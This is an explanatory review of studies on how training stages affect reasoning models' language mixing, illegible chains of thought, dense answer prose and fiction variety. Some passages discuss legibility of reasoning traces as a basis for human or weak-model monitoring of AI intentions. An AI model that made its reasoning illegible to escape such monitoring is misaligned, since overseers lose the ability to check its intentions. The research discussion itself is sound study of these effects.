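Blocking English may also lower accuracy simply because a model about to write "undefined" has to pick a less likely word and continue from a sentence it wouldn't normally have written. Li and colleagues acknowledge this problem. A model trained to reason only in Chinese might lose much less accuracy.

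They also describe mixing as strategic, which seems too strong. They compared answers with and without each language switch. About 76% of the switches they collected from the entrance exam questions, some natural and some forced, made no difference to whether the answer was right, while 14% helped and 10% hurt. They then trained a small classifier to predict which switches would help, and used it to block or force switches. Accuracy on these questions rose by 2.9 points on average, but each test set had only about 24 questions, so this is less than one extra right answer per test. On the larger set of maths problems, the gain was 1.6 points.

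Wang and colleagues controlled the script instead of the language. They restricted three distilled R1 models to reasoning in certain scripts, such as the Latin alphabet or Chinese characters, but let them write the final answer in any script. The figures below are the average percentages of logic puzzles solved.

| Language of the puzzle | No restriction | Its own script | Latin script | Chinese characters |
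|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 83 | 82 | 82 | 57 |
| French | 70 | 71 | 71 | 51 |
| Chinese | 66 | 65 | 56 | 65 |
| Arabic | 31 | 29 | 45 | 41 |
| Hindi | 35 | 5 | 59 | 39 |
| Japanese | 32 | 33 | 53 | 31 |

Restricting the models to one script barely affected their performance in English, French or Chinese. These models rarely mixed languages on English puzzles, so the restriction had little to change there, whereas QwQ-32B-Preview mixed them in most of its Chinese answers. In Hindi, the models performed far worse when they could use only the Hindi script. But they did better when they reasoned entirely in the Latin script, presumably in English, than when they could mix scripts freely.

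So the benefit seems to come from reasoning in a language the model knows well, not from moving between languages. Allowing both the Latin script and Chinese characters was no better on average than allowing the Latin script alone. The one strange exception was a model that solved 81% of the Arabic puzzles when it could use Arabic and Chinese characters together, but only 49% in the Latin script. Wang and colleagues also cite a study of logic puzzles by Xie and colleagues in which answers without mixing were more accurate.

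Some mixing may still be accidental. A model that is weak in Hindi benefits from switching to English, but an English word that makes no difference in a Chinese proof could become more common during training by chance.

### Traces that make no sense

Mixed-language text is readable to someone who knows both languages, but reasoning models sometimes produce text that is hard for anyone to understand. *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought* (Jose, 2025) tested 14 models and found that traces from R1, R1-Zero and QwQ often contained nonsensical phrases and random words, while those from Anthropic's Claude models were notably easier to follow. Legibility matters for safety because people may be able to detect harmful intentions by reading a model's reasoning.

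Jose scored each trace for illegibility, but R1's scores depend heavily on which company hosts the model. *R1 CoT illegibility revisited*, a short research note, repeats his test of R1 on science questions using the same code but a different hosting company. The average score was 2.30 instead of 4.30, and no trace scored above 5, whereas 29.4% of the original traces had scored above 7. Both companies seem to have compressed the model in the same way, so compression doesn't explain the difference. Much of the gibberish attributed to R1 may therefore have come from the original hosting company's set-up rather than from DeepSeek's training.

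Reinforcement learning can still produce nonsense by itself. *Exploring Reinforcement Learning Effects on Chain-of-Thought Legibility*, a project from autumn 2025, trained distilled R1 models on maths under various settings. Several runs reached high accuracy while their traces filled with nonsensical tokens, especially at high sampling temperatures. Temperature controls how often a model picks unlikely tokens. If one of two possible tokens has a 1% chance at a temperature of 1, it has about a 4.5% chance at 1.5. A trace of several thousand tokens will then contain many unlikely ones, and GRPO reinforces them all if the answer is right. DeepSeek lowered the temperature from 1 to 0.7 in R1's last stage of reinforcement learning because higher values made the text incoherent.

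It is less clear whether the illegible text helps. When Jose gave models only the legible parts of their traces, accuracy dropped heavily, so the models seem to have been using the rest. But when he sampled many answers to the same question, those with less legible traces were no more likely to be right. Comparing different questions would be misleading, because harder questions produce less legible traces. The two findings are compatible, because a model can depend on illegible reasoning even if legible reasoning would have worked just as well. Jose similarly concludes that reinforcement learning probably does produce meaningful illegible reasoning, but that it may not work much better than the legible kind.

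*Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (2026) treats a reasoning trace as legible if weaker models can follow it, since developers may want a cheap model to monitor an expensive one. A human reader's impression may not be the right standard of legibility. By the paper's definition, a trace in two languages could be legible, while a fluent English trace that skips difficult steps could be illegible.

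### Whether the problem reaches the final answer

The evidence on final answers, which are all that most people read, is more reassuring. Jose found that R1, R1-Zero and QwQ returned to perfectly coherent text after illegible reasoning. Wang and colleagues found that final answers mostly stayed in the language of the question even when the reasoning did not. They attribute this to training that rewards the final answer, but that can't be the whole explanation, because a maths verifier doesn't check the language of the sentences around the result. Imitation and preference training, which most reasoning models also go through, seem a more likely cause.

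R1-Zero had neither, but the final section of its output gave only the result, so it contained hardly any prose that could become unreadable. Its low chat scores are not good evidence of damage either, because nobody had trained it to write for users.

R1's first stage of reinforcement learning is a better test because it concentrated on reasoning and started from a model that could already write readable answers. The judges in the two chat tests saw only the final section of each response. One chat score rose by about 6 points, the other fell by about 4, and instruction-following hardly changed. The language reward was active throughout, so these results don't show what would have happened if the traces had been allowed to deteriorate. DeepSeek's experiment without that reward could have shown this, but Guo and colleagues report only its results for language consistency, maths and code.

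Guo and colleagues warn that R1 may both reason and reply in English when asked a question in a language other than English or Chinese. They think the cause may be the base model, whose training text was mainly English and Chinese. If so, the base model explains both the English reasoning and the English reply, and one need not have caused the other.

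## Whether AI answers have become harder to read

Models like R1-Zero produced garbled reasoning, but most of their final answers were readable. Complaints about current commercial models are about the answers themselves, which are grammatical but dense. Programmers call one version of this style "Claudish", after Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code. In the University of Waterloo's *Q and A with the Experts*, the computer scientist Yuntian Deng describes it as very short statements about complicated relationships, written in compact technical vocabulary such as "load-bearing" and "gated on". He built a translator to help people read it, which has had over a million views on X. He also says the style becomes easy with practice and that he now catches himself using it, so some of the difficulty may be unfamiliarity.

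Clark, Martin and Mahowald (2026), in *Why is AI-generated language so hard to understand?*, looked for a cause of these complaints in the text itself. They collected answers from 14 models in three settings:

- In chat, twelve models discussed ten everyday topics, such as getting a first dog, with a simulated user played by another model.
- In coding, nine models looked for bugs in five software projects and explained their fixes to a simulated owner.
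- In essays, all 14 models wrote ten answers to each of seven school assignments, 980 in total.

The nine models that did the coding are at or near the frontier. They are four Claude models, three versions of GPT-5.6, GLM-5 and Kimi K2.5. The other five are small open models from the Llama 3.1 and Olmo 3 families, including two base models that wrote only essays.

### Features that slow readers down

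Clark and colleagues counted features that earlier research had linked to slower or more difficult reading. One is a stack of three or more nouns, as when Claude Sonnet 5 told a user, "You've basically installed a horror movie soundtrack generator in your skull." The reader has to work out that the generator makes soundtracks and that the soundtracks are for horror movies, because there are no small words to show how the nouns fit together. Some stacks can also be read in two ways, as in the headline "Squad Helps Dog Bite Victim".

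Another feature is an object relative clause without "that". In "a first name he'd never hear anyone use", the reader has to keep the name in mind until the last word, "use", shows how it fits in. Adding "that" after "name" would at least signal that a clause is coming.

The remaining features are nouns used as verbs ("calendar it"), lifeless subjects paired with verbs that normally need a living subject ("The whole conversation is eating its own tail"), long gaps between words that belong together, and rare combinations of words. As an example of a rare combination, Claude Opus 5 wrote, "Every behavioral test was verified red against the original," presumably meaning that each test failed on the old code. It used the same wording four times in one conversation.

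Most of these constructions save words. "This asymmetry bites" is shorter than "this asymmetry causes a problem", and "calendar it" is shorter than "put it in your calendar". Clark and colleagues therefore suspect that something in training rewards models for packing more information into fewer tokens.

### Comparisons with people and with paraphrases

Clark and colleagues compared the chats with film and television subtitles, the coding answers with posts on the question-and-answer site StackExchange, and the essays with 2,934 high-scoring essays by American school students. All nine frontier and near-frontier models used rare word combinations more often than people did, and more often paired inanimate subjects with verbs that usually describe living things. In conversation, most of the models also used more stacked nouns, longer gaps between related words, and more object relative clauses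 without "that".

The first of these findings is based only on the student essays, because the researchers had no human figures for those two features in chat or coding. The students were in grades 6 to 12 (roughly ages 11 to 18), and an experienced adult writer might also use more unusual word combinations than they do without being harder to read. Subtitles aren't an ideal match for chatbot answers either, because film dialogue rarely includes explanations such as the pros and cons of renting a home.

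The second comparison avoids this problem by using each model's own sentences. A program translated every sentence into Japanese and back into English, which changes the wording but keeps roughly the same meaning. If a feature becomes rarer after translation, the model had used it even though another wording was available. Nearly all the frontier models' answers had more rare word combinations before translation than after, and the same was mostly true of nouns used as verbs, inanimate subjects and clauses without "that".

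Machine translation tends to replace unusual wording with common wording whoever wrote the text, so human prose would probably lose some of these features too. But answers from the Llama models and the Olmo base model changed little, so translation can't explain the whole effect. The effect was also weaker in essays than in chat and coding. Only two models had significantly different numbers of stacked nouns in their essays after translation, and the gaps between related words stayed the same or grew slightly. Clark and colleagues suggest that long conversations encourage more compression, which fits the complaints about coding agents.

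Some of the sentences counted in the study are easy to read. For example, few readers would stumble over "leave the job you hate", which contains an object relative clause without "that". The models also used fewer object relative clauses with "that" than their paraphrases did, although readers also find this type harder than some other clauses. The counts are therefore clearer evidence of the models' tendency to leave out optional words than of how much harder their answers are to read. No human readers took part in the study.

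### The Olmo and Claude comparisons

The best evidence about training comes from the Olmo family. The difference between a model's wording and its paraphrase grew from the base model to the Instruct model and again to the reasoning model, Olmo 3 Think. Think has only 7 billion parameters, but its results resembled those of the frontier models, so the dense style doesn't require a very large model. Llama 3.1 Instruct, an ordinary chat model, showed little of this style, which suggests that turning a base model into an assistant isn't enough to produce it.

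*AI writing has become harder to read. This is why* (Physics arXiv Blog, 2026) concludes that the effect grows with the kind of training that improves maths and code. Comparing Olmo 3 Think with Olmo 3 Instruct doesn't fully support this. Both models went through RLVR, but they differ in their imitation and preference data, so Think's denser style may come from that data instead. A technical problem in Clark and colleagues' study also gave Think different opening instructions from the other models in chat and essays.

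The base model wrote only essays, so the full three-way comparison depends on 70 essays from each model, in the setting where the effects were smallest. Clark and colleagues say that it isn't feasible to study frontier models as their developers train them, but anyone can download copies of Olmo 3 from before and after RLVR. If the same prompts produced much denser answers after RLVR than before, there would be far stronger evidence that the reward makes answers denser. If the answers were already dense after imitation, developers would do better to change the examples the model imitates.

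Claude Opus 5.5's results are a reason to doubt that the style is an unavoidable result of better coding. It scored lower than its predecessor, Opus 5, on 19 of 21 comparisons across the three settings, and in eight of them the 95% confidence intervals didn't overlap. Anthropic presumably didn't cut back on code training for the newer model, so it must have changed something else, perhaps by rewarding clearer answers. Clark and colleagues take the result as a sign that developers can reward models for communicating well, but it doesn't show what made Opus 5's answers dense.

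Pretraining is another possible cause. *The Density of Thought* (Kalhan, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, 2026) reports that pretrained models gave the words in complex Wikipedia sentences a higher average probability than those in simple ones. The ratio rose from 1.40 for a 2019 model to 1.50 for a 2023 model, and both models predate the term RLVR. However, complex sentences are usually longer, and words late in a long sentence are easier to predict because more text comes before them, so the ratio may reflect length rather than complexity. Clark and colleagues' results also count against pretraining as the cause, since the base models were among the closest to the student essays.

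### A model trained to use fewer words

Clark and colleagues' second experiment tests whether pressure to be brief can change a model's grammar. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a small chat model, to turn a structured description of an event into an English sentence. They used GRPO with the reward

reward = correct × well formatted − λ × number of tokens,

where the first two terms are each 1 or 0, and λ sets the cost of each token. Many of the events had two correct descriptions that differed by one token, such as "knew the answer was wrong" and "knew that the answer was wrong".

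Suppose the shorter sentence has seven tokens and the longer one eight. With λ at 0.1, their rewards are 0.3 and 0.2. If half the sentences in a group are of each kind, the average reward is 0.25, so the short ones get an advantage of +0.05 and the long ones −0.05. (The researchers left out the division by the standard deviation.) The difference is small, but it favours the shorter sentence every time. With λ at zero, both rewards are 1 and both advantages are zero.

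A KL penalty limits how far this can go. In the ideal solution, the odds of choosing the shorter sentence over the longer one are the starting model's odds multiplied by

e^(λΔ/β),

where Δ is the number of tokens saved and β is the strength of the KL penalty. With β at 0.04 and λ at 0.03, saving one token multiplies the odds by about 2.1, so a model that chose the short version half the time would choose it 68% of the time. With λ at 0.1, it would do so 92% of the time. If there is no KL penalty, the formula sets no limit, and the preference can keep growing for as long as training continues.

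The results followed this pattern. Without the KL penalty, even the smallest length penalty made the model omit "that" more than 98% of the time in the constructions it had trained on. With the KL penalty, the preference for omitting it grew more gradually. People vary their choice with the context, and are more likely to include "that" when what follows is hard to predict.

The habit also spread to similar phrases that the model hadn't trained on, such as "sure the door was locked". It spread much less to unrelated constructions. Clark and colleagues tested four, and only one changed. The model came to prefer "the old house's roof" to "the roof of the old house", but only when there was no KL penalty. The claim about code and prose requires that training on one task change how a model writes elsewhere, and this is a small example of that. But a letter or a report is very different from an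 event description.

The runs without a length penalty are more relevant to RLVR, because they rewarded only a correct, properly formatted sentence. When there was no KL penalty either, the model's preference for the short version ended up anywhere between 0% and 100%, depending on the random seed. So rewarding correctness changed the style, sometimes completely, but in no consistent direction, as we would expect if the style had no connection with correctness.

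If maths and code rewards worked like this, different companies' models should have changed in different ways. Clark and colleagues found instead that all nine frontier and near-frontier models they studied shared some features. The models must have had some common influence, or they may have learned the style from one another's output.

A limit on length could be the common cause. Clark and colleagues argue that pressure for brevity is more likely to come with verifiable rewards, because long contexts are costly and training on human feedback tends to reward longer answers. Their argument is reasonable, but they call it speculation, and they didn't train any model on maths or code. Length penalties used in practice can also be much milder than theirs. *DAPO*'s, for example, applies only to very long answers, so dropping a "that" would seldom affect the score. Most of the tokens in such an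 answer are in the reasoning trace, and the compressed style would still have to spread from there to the final answer.

Developers may want short answers to save money. When OpenAI released a new everyday model in March 2026, the analyst Holger Mueller told SiliconANGLE (2026) that shorter responses would save the company money because they use fewer tokens. A penalty for length in ordinary chat training could therefore produce dense prose even without training on maths or code problems. Clark and colleagues' experiment is equally good evidence for this explanation, because it supports the idea that rewards can make writing denser, but not that a reward for correct maths and code does so.

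### How hard readers find the answers

Other measurements suggest that the difference from human writing is often small. *The Cognitive Cost of LLM Writing* (2026) compared human texts with rewrites by language models and predicted how long people would take to read each. The predicted time per word was 1.57% longer for the rewrites (233.4 milliseconds against 229.9), but they were 2.66% shorter, so the predicted total fell by 1.19%. But these predictions can't account for the effort of rereading a sentence that made no sense the first time. A model also has less freedom to be obscure when it rewrites someone else's text than when it explains its own work.

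*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found a somewhat larger gap in Spanish. Answers from 15 models to legal questions averaged 40.3 on a reading-ease scale, where higher is easier, compared with 45.2 for answers by human experts. Twelve of the models scored below the human average. But the scale depends heavily on sentence length, so it would not capture most of the features that Clark and colleagues counted.

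One study of grammar suggests the opposite. *More Aligned, Less Diverse?* (2026) found that models from 2025 write sentences 15% to 30% longer than those in human news articles, whereas 2023 models wrote shorter sentences than humans. Yet a computer grammar of English needed less time and memory to analyse the newer models' sentences than either the older models' or the journalists'. It could analyse nearly 99% of the newest models' sentences and about 94% to 95% of the human ones. So the newer models' sentences are longer but more regular in structure. However, a program can analyse the grammar of an unclear phrase such as "verified red" without working out what the writer meant.

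Few studies look at what happens when real users read the answers. In *When AI Becomes Hard to Understand*, Wang, Bilal and Zaman (2026) studied more than 84,000 ChatGPT and Gemini conversations about money and health from July to October 2025. They looked for users who repeated a request or asked for an explanation after apparently misunderstanding the answer. Neither the length nor the readability of answers was consistently related to these behaviours. Short answers with a more varied vocabulary were followed by fewer repeated requests, but this association weakened as answers got longer.

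Repeated requests are a rough measure of difficulty, because people also repeat a request when an answer is wrong or unhelpful, and many who are confused give up. The conversations took place before the complaints about GPT-5.2, and the study doesn't track whether newer models cause more confusion than older ones. The study does show that a readability score is a poor guide to whether an answer will confuse someone. People looking up a simple fact also had less trouble than people trying to learn something or compare options.

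Models can also change how difficult their answers are when asked. *Explain Like I'm 5 or Whatever I Choose* (2026) asked models for explanations aimed at different audiences. When the intended reader changed from a college student to someone more expert, GPT-5.1 used more jargon on 93% of 459 questions, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on all of them. This suggests that dense answers are at least partly a default style rather than a lost ability, though Clark and colleagues tested neither model. If so, the problem would be easier to fix, because developers would only have to change that default.

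### Whether users have become harder to please

Complaints could increase even if the answers stayed the same, because people get used to better models. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) tests this with votes from Chatbot Arena, where users compare answers from two unnamed models and can choose either one, call it a tie or say that both are bad. The study kept only votes on models that don't change, such as dated versions and models with published parameters, which left 1,260,967 votes from May 2023 to August 2024.

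For the same pair of unchanged models, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by an average of 1.71 percentage points a month. That is about 21 points a year, a fast rise given that the overall share was 17.1%. The share rose in all 14 pairs that had at least 50 votes in both an early and a late period, and their average went from 15.5% to 23.3%.

The rise was still 1.57 points a month after Chen and colleagues accounted for the language, subject, difficulty and length of the prompts, so harder questions don't fully explain it. A change in who was voting can't fully explain it either, because among voters who used the site for at least a month, the same person's share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.90 points a month. (The data identify voters by internet address, so two people in one household may count as one.) Newcomers also became harsher, as someone who arrived a month later was 1.25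 points more likely to reject both answers in their first recorded vote.

Voters' choices between the two answers were much more stable. In 2024, those who preferred one answer picked the stronger model about as often at the end of the period as at the start. They could still tell which answer was better, but were less willing to call it good enough. Across the whole site, the share of "both are bad" votes was 19.4% in May 2023 and 20.6% in August 2024, even though the average model in 2024 would be expected to score about 78% against its 2023 counterpart.

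So a growing number of complaints isn't good evidence that models have got worse. But the study doesn't show that the recent complaints about readability are wrong. Its data end in August 2024, before developers turned heavily to reasoning models. The votes also concern the whole answer, which someone might reject because it is wrong, lazy or badly formatted, and the researchers had no access to the text.

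Users also compared GPT-5.2 with earlier releases, and according to Tech Newsday they spent weeks describing its prose as harder to read and less fluid. Rising standards alone shouldn't make the newer model seem worse, because they should make people harsher about old and new models alike. But many of these users were probably comparing GPT-5.2 with their memory of an older model, while Arena voters saw the two answers side by side. Memory is less reliable, since people may forget the older model's faults. Still, Altman's admission makes it unlikely that they imagined the whole problem.

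Chen and colleagues' method suggests a fairer test of readability. Of the 18 unchanged models with the most votes, 17 seemed to get significantly worse, and the average decline across all 18 was 1.40 points a month. When the researchers subtracted the monthly changes they had measured on other models, the average decline fell to 0.19 points a month. To test readability, researchers could similarly give the same people saved answers from old and new models, in random order and without the models' names. If the newer answers took longer to understand, rising standards couldn't be the reason.

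### OpenAI's models after GPT-5.2

OpenAI first tried to fix the problem about five weeks after Altman's remarks. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.3 Instant* (2026), published on 3 March, announced a replacement for the everyday version of GPT-5.2. The company said the old model's tone could feel "cringe" and the new one had a smoother style, with fewer warnings and fewer phrases like "Stop. Take a breath." It also claimed better writing and fewer factual errors, so improving the tone apparently didn't require giving up accuracy in this release.

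OpenAI illustrated these claims with pairs of answers but gave no results from readers, and not all the pairs are convincing. In one, a user asks why they can't find love in San Francisco. GPT-5.2's answer opens by reassuring the user that they aren't broken, which GPT-5.3's answer sensibly leaves out, but the new answer gives nine numbered explanations where the old one gave six. Another pair, on the flight of an arrow, shows an obvious improvement. The old answer starts with a long account of what the model won't help with, and the new one goes straight to the calculation. That makes the answer more useful, though the change has more to do with caution than with prose.

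Early reactions to GPT-5.4 were favourable, but the praise was mostly for things other than the readability of its answers. In *GPT-5.4 Is A Substantial Upgrade*, the blogger thezvi found it worth using alongside Claude Opus 4.6, which he hadn't thought was true of GPT-5.2. In a review by Every, the programmer Kieran Klaassen said that the model's thinking was readable enough for him to notice when it was going wrong and correct it. This helps someone supervising a coding agent, but it concerns the visible reasoning and not the final answer. TechRadar's *Sam Altman says GPT-5.4 is his 'favorite model to talk to'* reports praise from the head of the company that sells the model, along with an outside tester's criticisms that it had poor design sense, had a poor grasp of real-world context and stopped before finishing tasks.

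None of this shows that readers found the newer models' prose clearer than GPT-5.2's, let alone better than GPT-4.5's, the standard Altman set. Clark and colleagues found that the three GPT-5.6 models still used more rare word combinations and more inanimate subjects than the student essays did. But they didn't test GPT-5.2 or GPT-4.5, so the writing of OpenAI's models could have improved a good deal since January and still have these features.

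## At which training stage fiction loses variety and style

Friedman complained that code rewards flatten a model's voice. This is a different fault from dense sentences, since a story can be easy to read and still sound like every other story the model writes. Olmo 3 allows a fairly direct test, because researchers can ask for fiction from the same model before and after RLVR. The results mostly suggest that the loss happens before RLVR. In two studies that measured variety after each training stage, RLVR accounted for between 0% and 7% of the loss on the main measures.

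### Measuring variety

Researchers measure variety by asking a model for several answers to one prompt and comparing them. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* uses a small language model to turn each story into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that stories with similar meanings get similar lists. The distance between two stories is 1 minus the cosine of the angle between their embeddings. This distance is 0 for stories with the same meaning and about 1 for unrelated ones. The variety score is the average distance over all pairs.

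Suppose a model writes four stories, three about a lighthouse keeper and one about a tax inspector. If any two lighthouse stories are 0.1 apart and each is 0.6 from the tax story, the average distance across the six pairs is 0.35. If the fourth story were also about the lighthouse keeper, and 0.1 from each of the others, the average would fall to 0.1.

The researchers also calculate a Vendi score, which estimates how many really different stories the model wrote. When stories are either identical or completely unrelated, the score is

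e^(−Σ p ln p),

where p is the share of the stories that are of each kind. Three identical stories and one unrelated one score 1.75, and four unrelated ones score 4. The Vendi score uses the same embeddings as the average distance, so it isn't independent evidence.

A third score measures variety of wording, which is separate from variety of content. It counts how many different short sequences of words appear, adjusted for length. "The old keeper climbed the stairs" and "An elderly man made his way up the tower" share hardly any words, but a reader would say they mean the same thing. On story prompts, the score rose from 0.23 for the Olmo 3 base model to 0.80 for the finished Think model, while variety of content fell by more than half. The wording score alone would have suggested that training made the stories more varied.

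### Olmo 3 stories after each stage

The researchers gave 500 story prompts to 7-billion-parameter versions of Olmo 3 and collected 16 stories for each. They deleted the reasoning traces before measuring the stories. The figures below are average distances, and the last column is calculated from them.

| Version | Base | After SFT | After DPO | After RLVR | RLVR's share of the fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
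| Think | 0.540 | 0.240 | 0.205 | 0.199 | 2% |
| Instruct | 0.540 | 0.276 | 0.225 | 0.202 | 7% |

By the Vendi score, the base model's 16 stories amounted to about seven different ones, while the finished models' stories amounted to fewer than three. Most of the loss came in the first imitation stage. The variety of Instruct's stories rose from 0.240 to 0.276 in its second imitation stage, which uses examples from more models, including GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.1. This restored only about an eighth of what fiction had lost. The researchers think the wider range of sources helped.

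They also tested six models trained by pure reinforcement learning, with rewards for maths, code, following instructions or a general mixture. The variety of their stories hardly changed, with scores between 0.523 and 0.546. The two trained on code scored 0.533 and 0.539. If rewarding correct code by itself made fiction less varied, these two models' stories should have been less varied.

But these models had not become much better at maths either, at least in this study's tests. On GSM8K they answered 50% to 61% of problems correctly at the first attempt, compared with 56% for the base model and 93% for Think. Training that barely changes a model's maths scores can't be expected to change its short stories much, but a longer run that produced a strong reasoner might have more effect.

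Writing out a reasoning trace also seems to make fiction slightly less varied. When the researchers switched off Think's reasoning, its score rose from 0.199 to 0.245, recovering about 13% of the loss. They suggest that the trace imposes a sort of template on the story. The rest of the loss remained, so asking for a direct answer doesn't fully restore the base model's variety.

### Rhythm, style and emotion

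In *Narrative Flattening*, Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026) studied both what happens within a story and how stories differ from each other. They took 3,023 stories from *The New Yorker* and smaller sets from a writing workshop and a self-publishing site, cut off the last 10% to 60% of each, and had four versions of the 32-billion-parameter Olmo Instruct model write the rest. They compared the models' endings with the originals.

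One of their measures is how unevenly a story moves between topics. They find the distance in meaning from each sentence to the next, then divide the standard deviation of these distances by their average. Distances of 1, 1, 1 and 3 give 0.58, and four distances of 1.5 give 0, though both add up to 6. A low score therefore means a steady pace, whether fast or slow. They measure style with embeddings designed to ignore content. The results below are for the *New Yorker* stories.

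| Measure | Authors | Base | After SFT | After DPO | After RLVR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unevenness of topic jumps | 0.105 | 0.096 | 0.089 | 0.081 | 0.081 |
| Variation in style between stories (authors = 1) | 1 | 6.03 | 0.84 | 0.49 | 0.52 |
| Distance from the authors' style | – | 0.25 | 0.41 | 0.53 | 0.52 |

In Li and colleagues' figures, SFT and DPO each account for half of the fall in the unevenness of topic jumps between the base model and the finished one. Unevenness stayed the same during RLVR, and variation in style rose very slightly, so the figures for that stage don't support their claim that each stage narrows the fiction on every measure.

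The large fall in style variation at SFT is harder to interpret, because the base model's score of 6.03 does not indicate good writing. Its sentences averaged about 41 words, compared with about 16 for the human writers. The researchers also used a high sampling temperature of 1.2, which makes a base model more likely to ramble. Some of the variety that SFT removed was probably noise. The base model also got only the start of the story, while the later versions got instructions to continue it in the same style, so both the training and the prompt changed at the first step in the table.

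The later versions all had the same instructions, and among them variation in style fell most with preference training (DPO). When a model wrote five endings to the same opening, their style varied 83% as much as the base model's after SFT, but only about 40% as much after DPO. In the 7-billion-parameter results, by contrast, SFT caused most of the loss. The two studies used different model sizes and temperatures, and one measured content while the other measured style, so both results could be right.

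Li and colleagues cite two papers that give plausible reasons for preference training to have this effect. Zhang and colleagues argue that the people who label preferences tend to favour familiar text. Hamilton and Mimno traced the names, settings and jobs that keep recurring in models' stories to preference data, not pretraining.

The emotional range of the stories changed too. The share of sentences that a classifier labelled as expressing conflict fell from 47% in the base model to 7.5% in the finished one, compared with 20% for the authors. Neutral sentences rose from 13% to 45%, compared with 29% for the authors.

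One could call this good editing, since the base model's writing was overwrought. Li and colleagues disagree, partly because they say the finished model was further from the human authors than the base model was. But their own figures show that the finished model was closer on conflict, with about 12 points too little compared with the base model's 27 points too much, and that the two were equally far off on neutral sentences.

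The paper's other argument is better. Conflict, surprise and curiosity together made up 41% of sentences in the human writers' endings in *The New Yorker*, but only 23% on the self-publishing site. In the finished model's endings, that share varied by at most about 3 percentage points across the three sets of stories. A good editor would presumably not give a literary story and an amateur one the same emotional intensity.

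Li and colleagues also found a fall in charged emotion in Llama 3.1 8B, whose finished version is an ordinary chat model rather than one trained to reason. The share of sentences expressing conflict, surprise or curiosity fell from 68% in the base version to 35% in the finished one. That is much closer to the human authors' 41% than Olmo's 20% is, so the amount of flattening varies between developers.

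### Recognisable style

A model's stories could differ from one another and still all be recognisable as machine-written. In *Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs*, Anand, Singh and colleagues (2026) gave base models and their finished counterparts the same openings from stories, essays, news, opinion pieces and scientific abstracts, then ran the resulting texts through commercial and academic detectors. Pangram, the most accurate detector in their tests, flagged 98.5% of the finished models' texts as AI-written and 9.2% of the base models'. In one story, the finished Qwen2.5-7B wrote that "the wind whispered its secrets as it played through the branches".

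Part of this gap comes from the prompts, because the finished models got instructions and the base models did not. But when three of the finished models got the same bare text as their base models, their detection rates on Pangram or a similar detector were still 31 to 90 points higher. Post-training therefore seems to make text more recognisable. Ordinary chat models such as Gemma 2 and Mistral 7B are already near the top of the scale, and RLVR can hardly raise a detection rate of 99%.

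Anand and colleagues compared the stages less directly, by measuring how many points the detection rate fell when they intervened in each model's internal activity. A larger drop means that more of the detectable style could be removed at that stage.

| Type of text | Model | After SFT | After DPO | After RLVR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fiction | Tülu 3 | 56.0 | 0.0 | 1.0 |
| Fiction | Olmo 3 | −2.0 | 2.0 | 3.0 |
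| News | Tülu 3 | 12.3 | 12.0 | 28.3 |
| News | Olmo 3 | −23.3 | 3.0 | 11.0 |
| Scientific abstracts | Tülu 3 | 59.1 | 4.0 | 1.0 |
| Scientific abstracts | Olmo 3 | 9.4 | 22.0 | 14.0 |

They conclude that the removable style is generally strongest after SFT, and that later stages contribute in news and abstracts. For fiction, this is true only of Tülu 3. The Olmo 3 figures are all within a few points of zero, and each comes from 100 texts, so they may be due to chance.

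These numbers don't show how much of the style each stage added. The intervention could remove almost none of the style from the finished Tülu 3 model's fiction, yet Pangram still flagged 99% of that model's texts, so the style was still there. It may have become harder to isolate after DPO, and this experiment therefore can't show how much of it came from RLVR.

### Whether the stories are better or worse

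None of these measurements shows whether a story is good. A model that strung random words together would have more variety than one that wrote the same excellent story every time. Readers might enjoy that excellent story even if a detector recognised it at once.

In Olmo 3, the judged quality of stories rose as their variety fell. According to *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, GPT-4.1-mini rated stories from the finished Think and Instruct models above the base model's in over 97% of comparisons. The models trained by pure reinforcement learning, which kept their variety, won about half of their comparisons with the base model.

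The base model is easy to beat because nobody had trained it to respond to a story prompt. The judge is also a chat model, so it may favour the polish that similar training produces. And it compares only two stories at a time, so it can't detect that a model keeps writing about lighthouse keepers. That repetition would matter to a magazine editor with a hundred submissions from the same model, though not to someone who asks for one bedtime story. The researchers treat the judge's verdicts as background rather than as their main evidence.

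In a small check by Anand and colleagues, people made 60 comparisons across the five types of text. Like the model judge, they rated the finished models above the base models, but by smaller margins. The gap was 0.86 points for fluency, compared with the judge's 1.69, and 1.00 for relevance, compared with 2.82. These ratings don't settle much about fiction, because a fluent and relevant story can still be dull.

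Li and colleagues cite Doshi and Hauser, who found that help from AI improved individual stories but made them more alike. They also cite West and Potts, who found that base models did better than their finished versions at tasks that need unpredictable output, including creative writing. Yang (2026), in *Beyond Surface Alignment*, says that raising a finished model's temperature usually adds variety but lowers quality. Yang got a better balance by switching between a base model and its finished version from token to token, which suggests that variety and quality conflict less than they seem to in a single model.

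OpenAI reported in September 2024 that people did not prefer o1-preview, its first reasoning model, on some language tasks. By August 2025, Platformer's columnist thought a later one, GPT-5, was better than its predecessors at creative writing. Both judgements are of finished products, so they don't show what RLVR did to the prose. None of the three checkpoint studies had readers compare stories from just before and just after that stage, a comparison needed to support Friedman's claim.

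### Causes and the order of training

Comparing checkpoints trained in sequence tends to make the first stage seem most responsible for the loss of variety. Once a model's stories are nearly all alike, later stages cannot remove much more variety, even if they would have removed a lot from a fresh model. For example, averaged over 15 kinds of task, DPO removed 23% of the base model's variety in Instruct but only 4% in Think, which had less variety left before DPO. Both ended at about the same level. RLVR may therefore account for only a small share of the loss partly because it comes last.

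RLVR can narrow a model's answers if earlier training has left some variety to remove. On GSM8K, the RLVR stage of Instruct's training removed 37% of the base model's variety, nearly as much as SFT had (39%). Some of that loss is harmless or even welcome, since wrong answers also add to variety. RLVR's reward also covers school maths but not fiction, so the same stage may well not affect stories.

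Another complication is that Olmo 3 Think learned to imitate QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1, which had both been through RLVR. If RLVR had flattened their prose, Think would have picked up the flat prose from them, and comparing its checkpoints would make the loss appear to come from SFT. The muted emotions in Llama 3.1's fiction show that fiction can become flatter without reasoning models as teachers, but such teachers could still flatten it.

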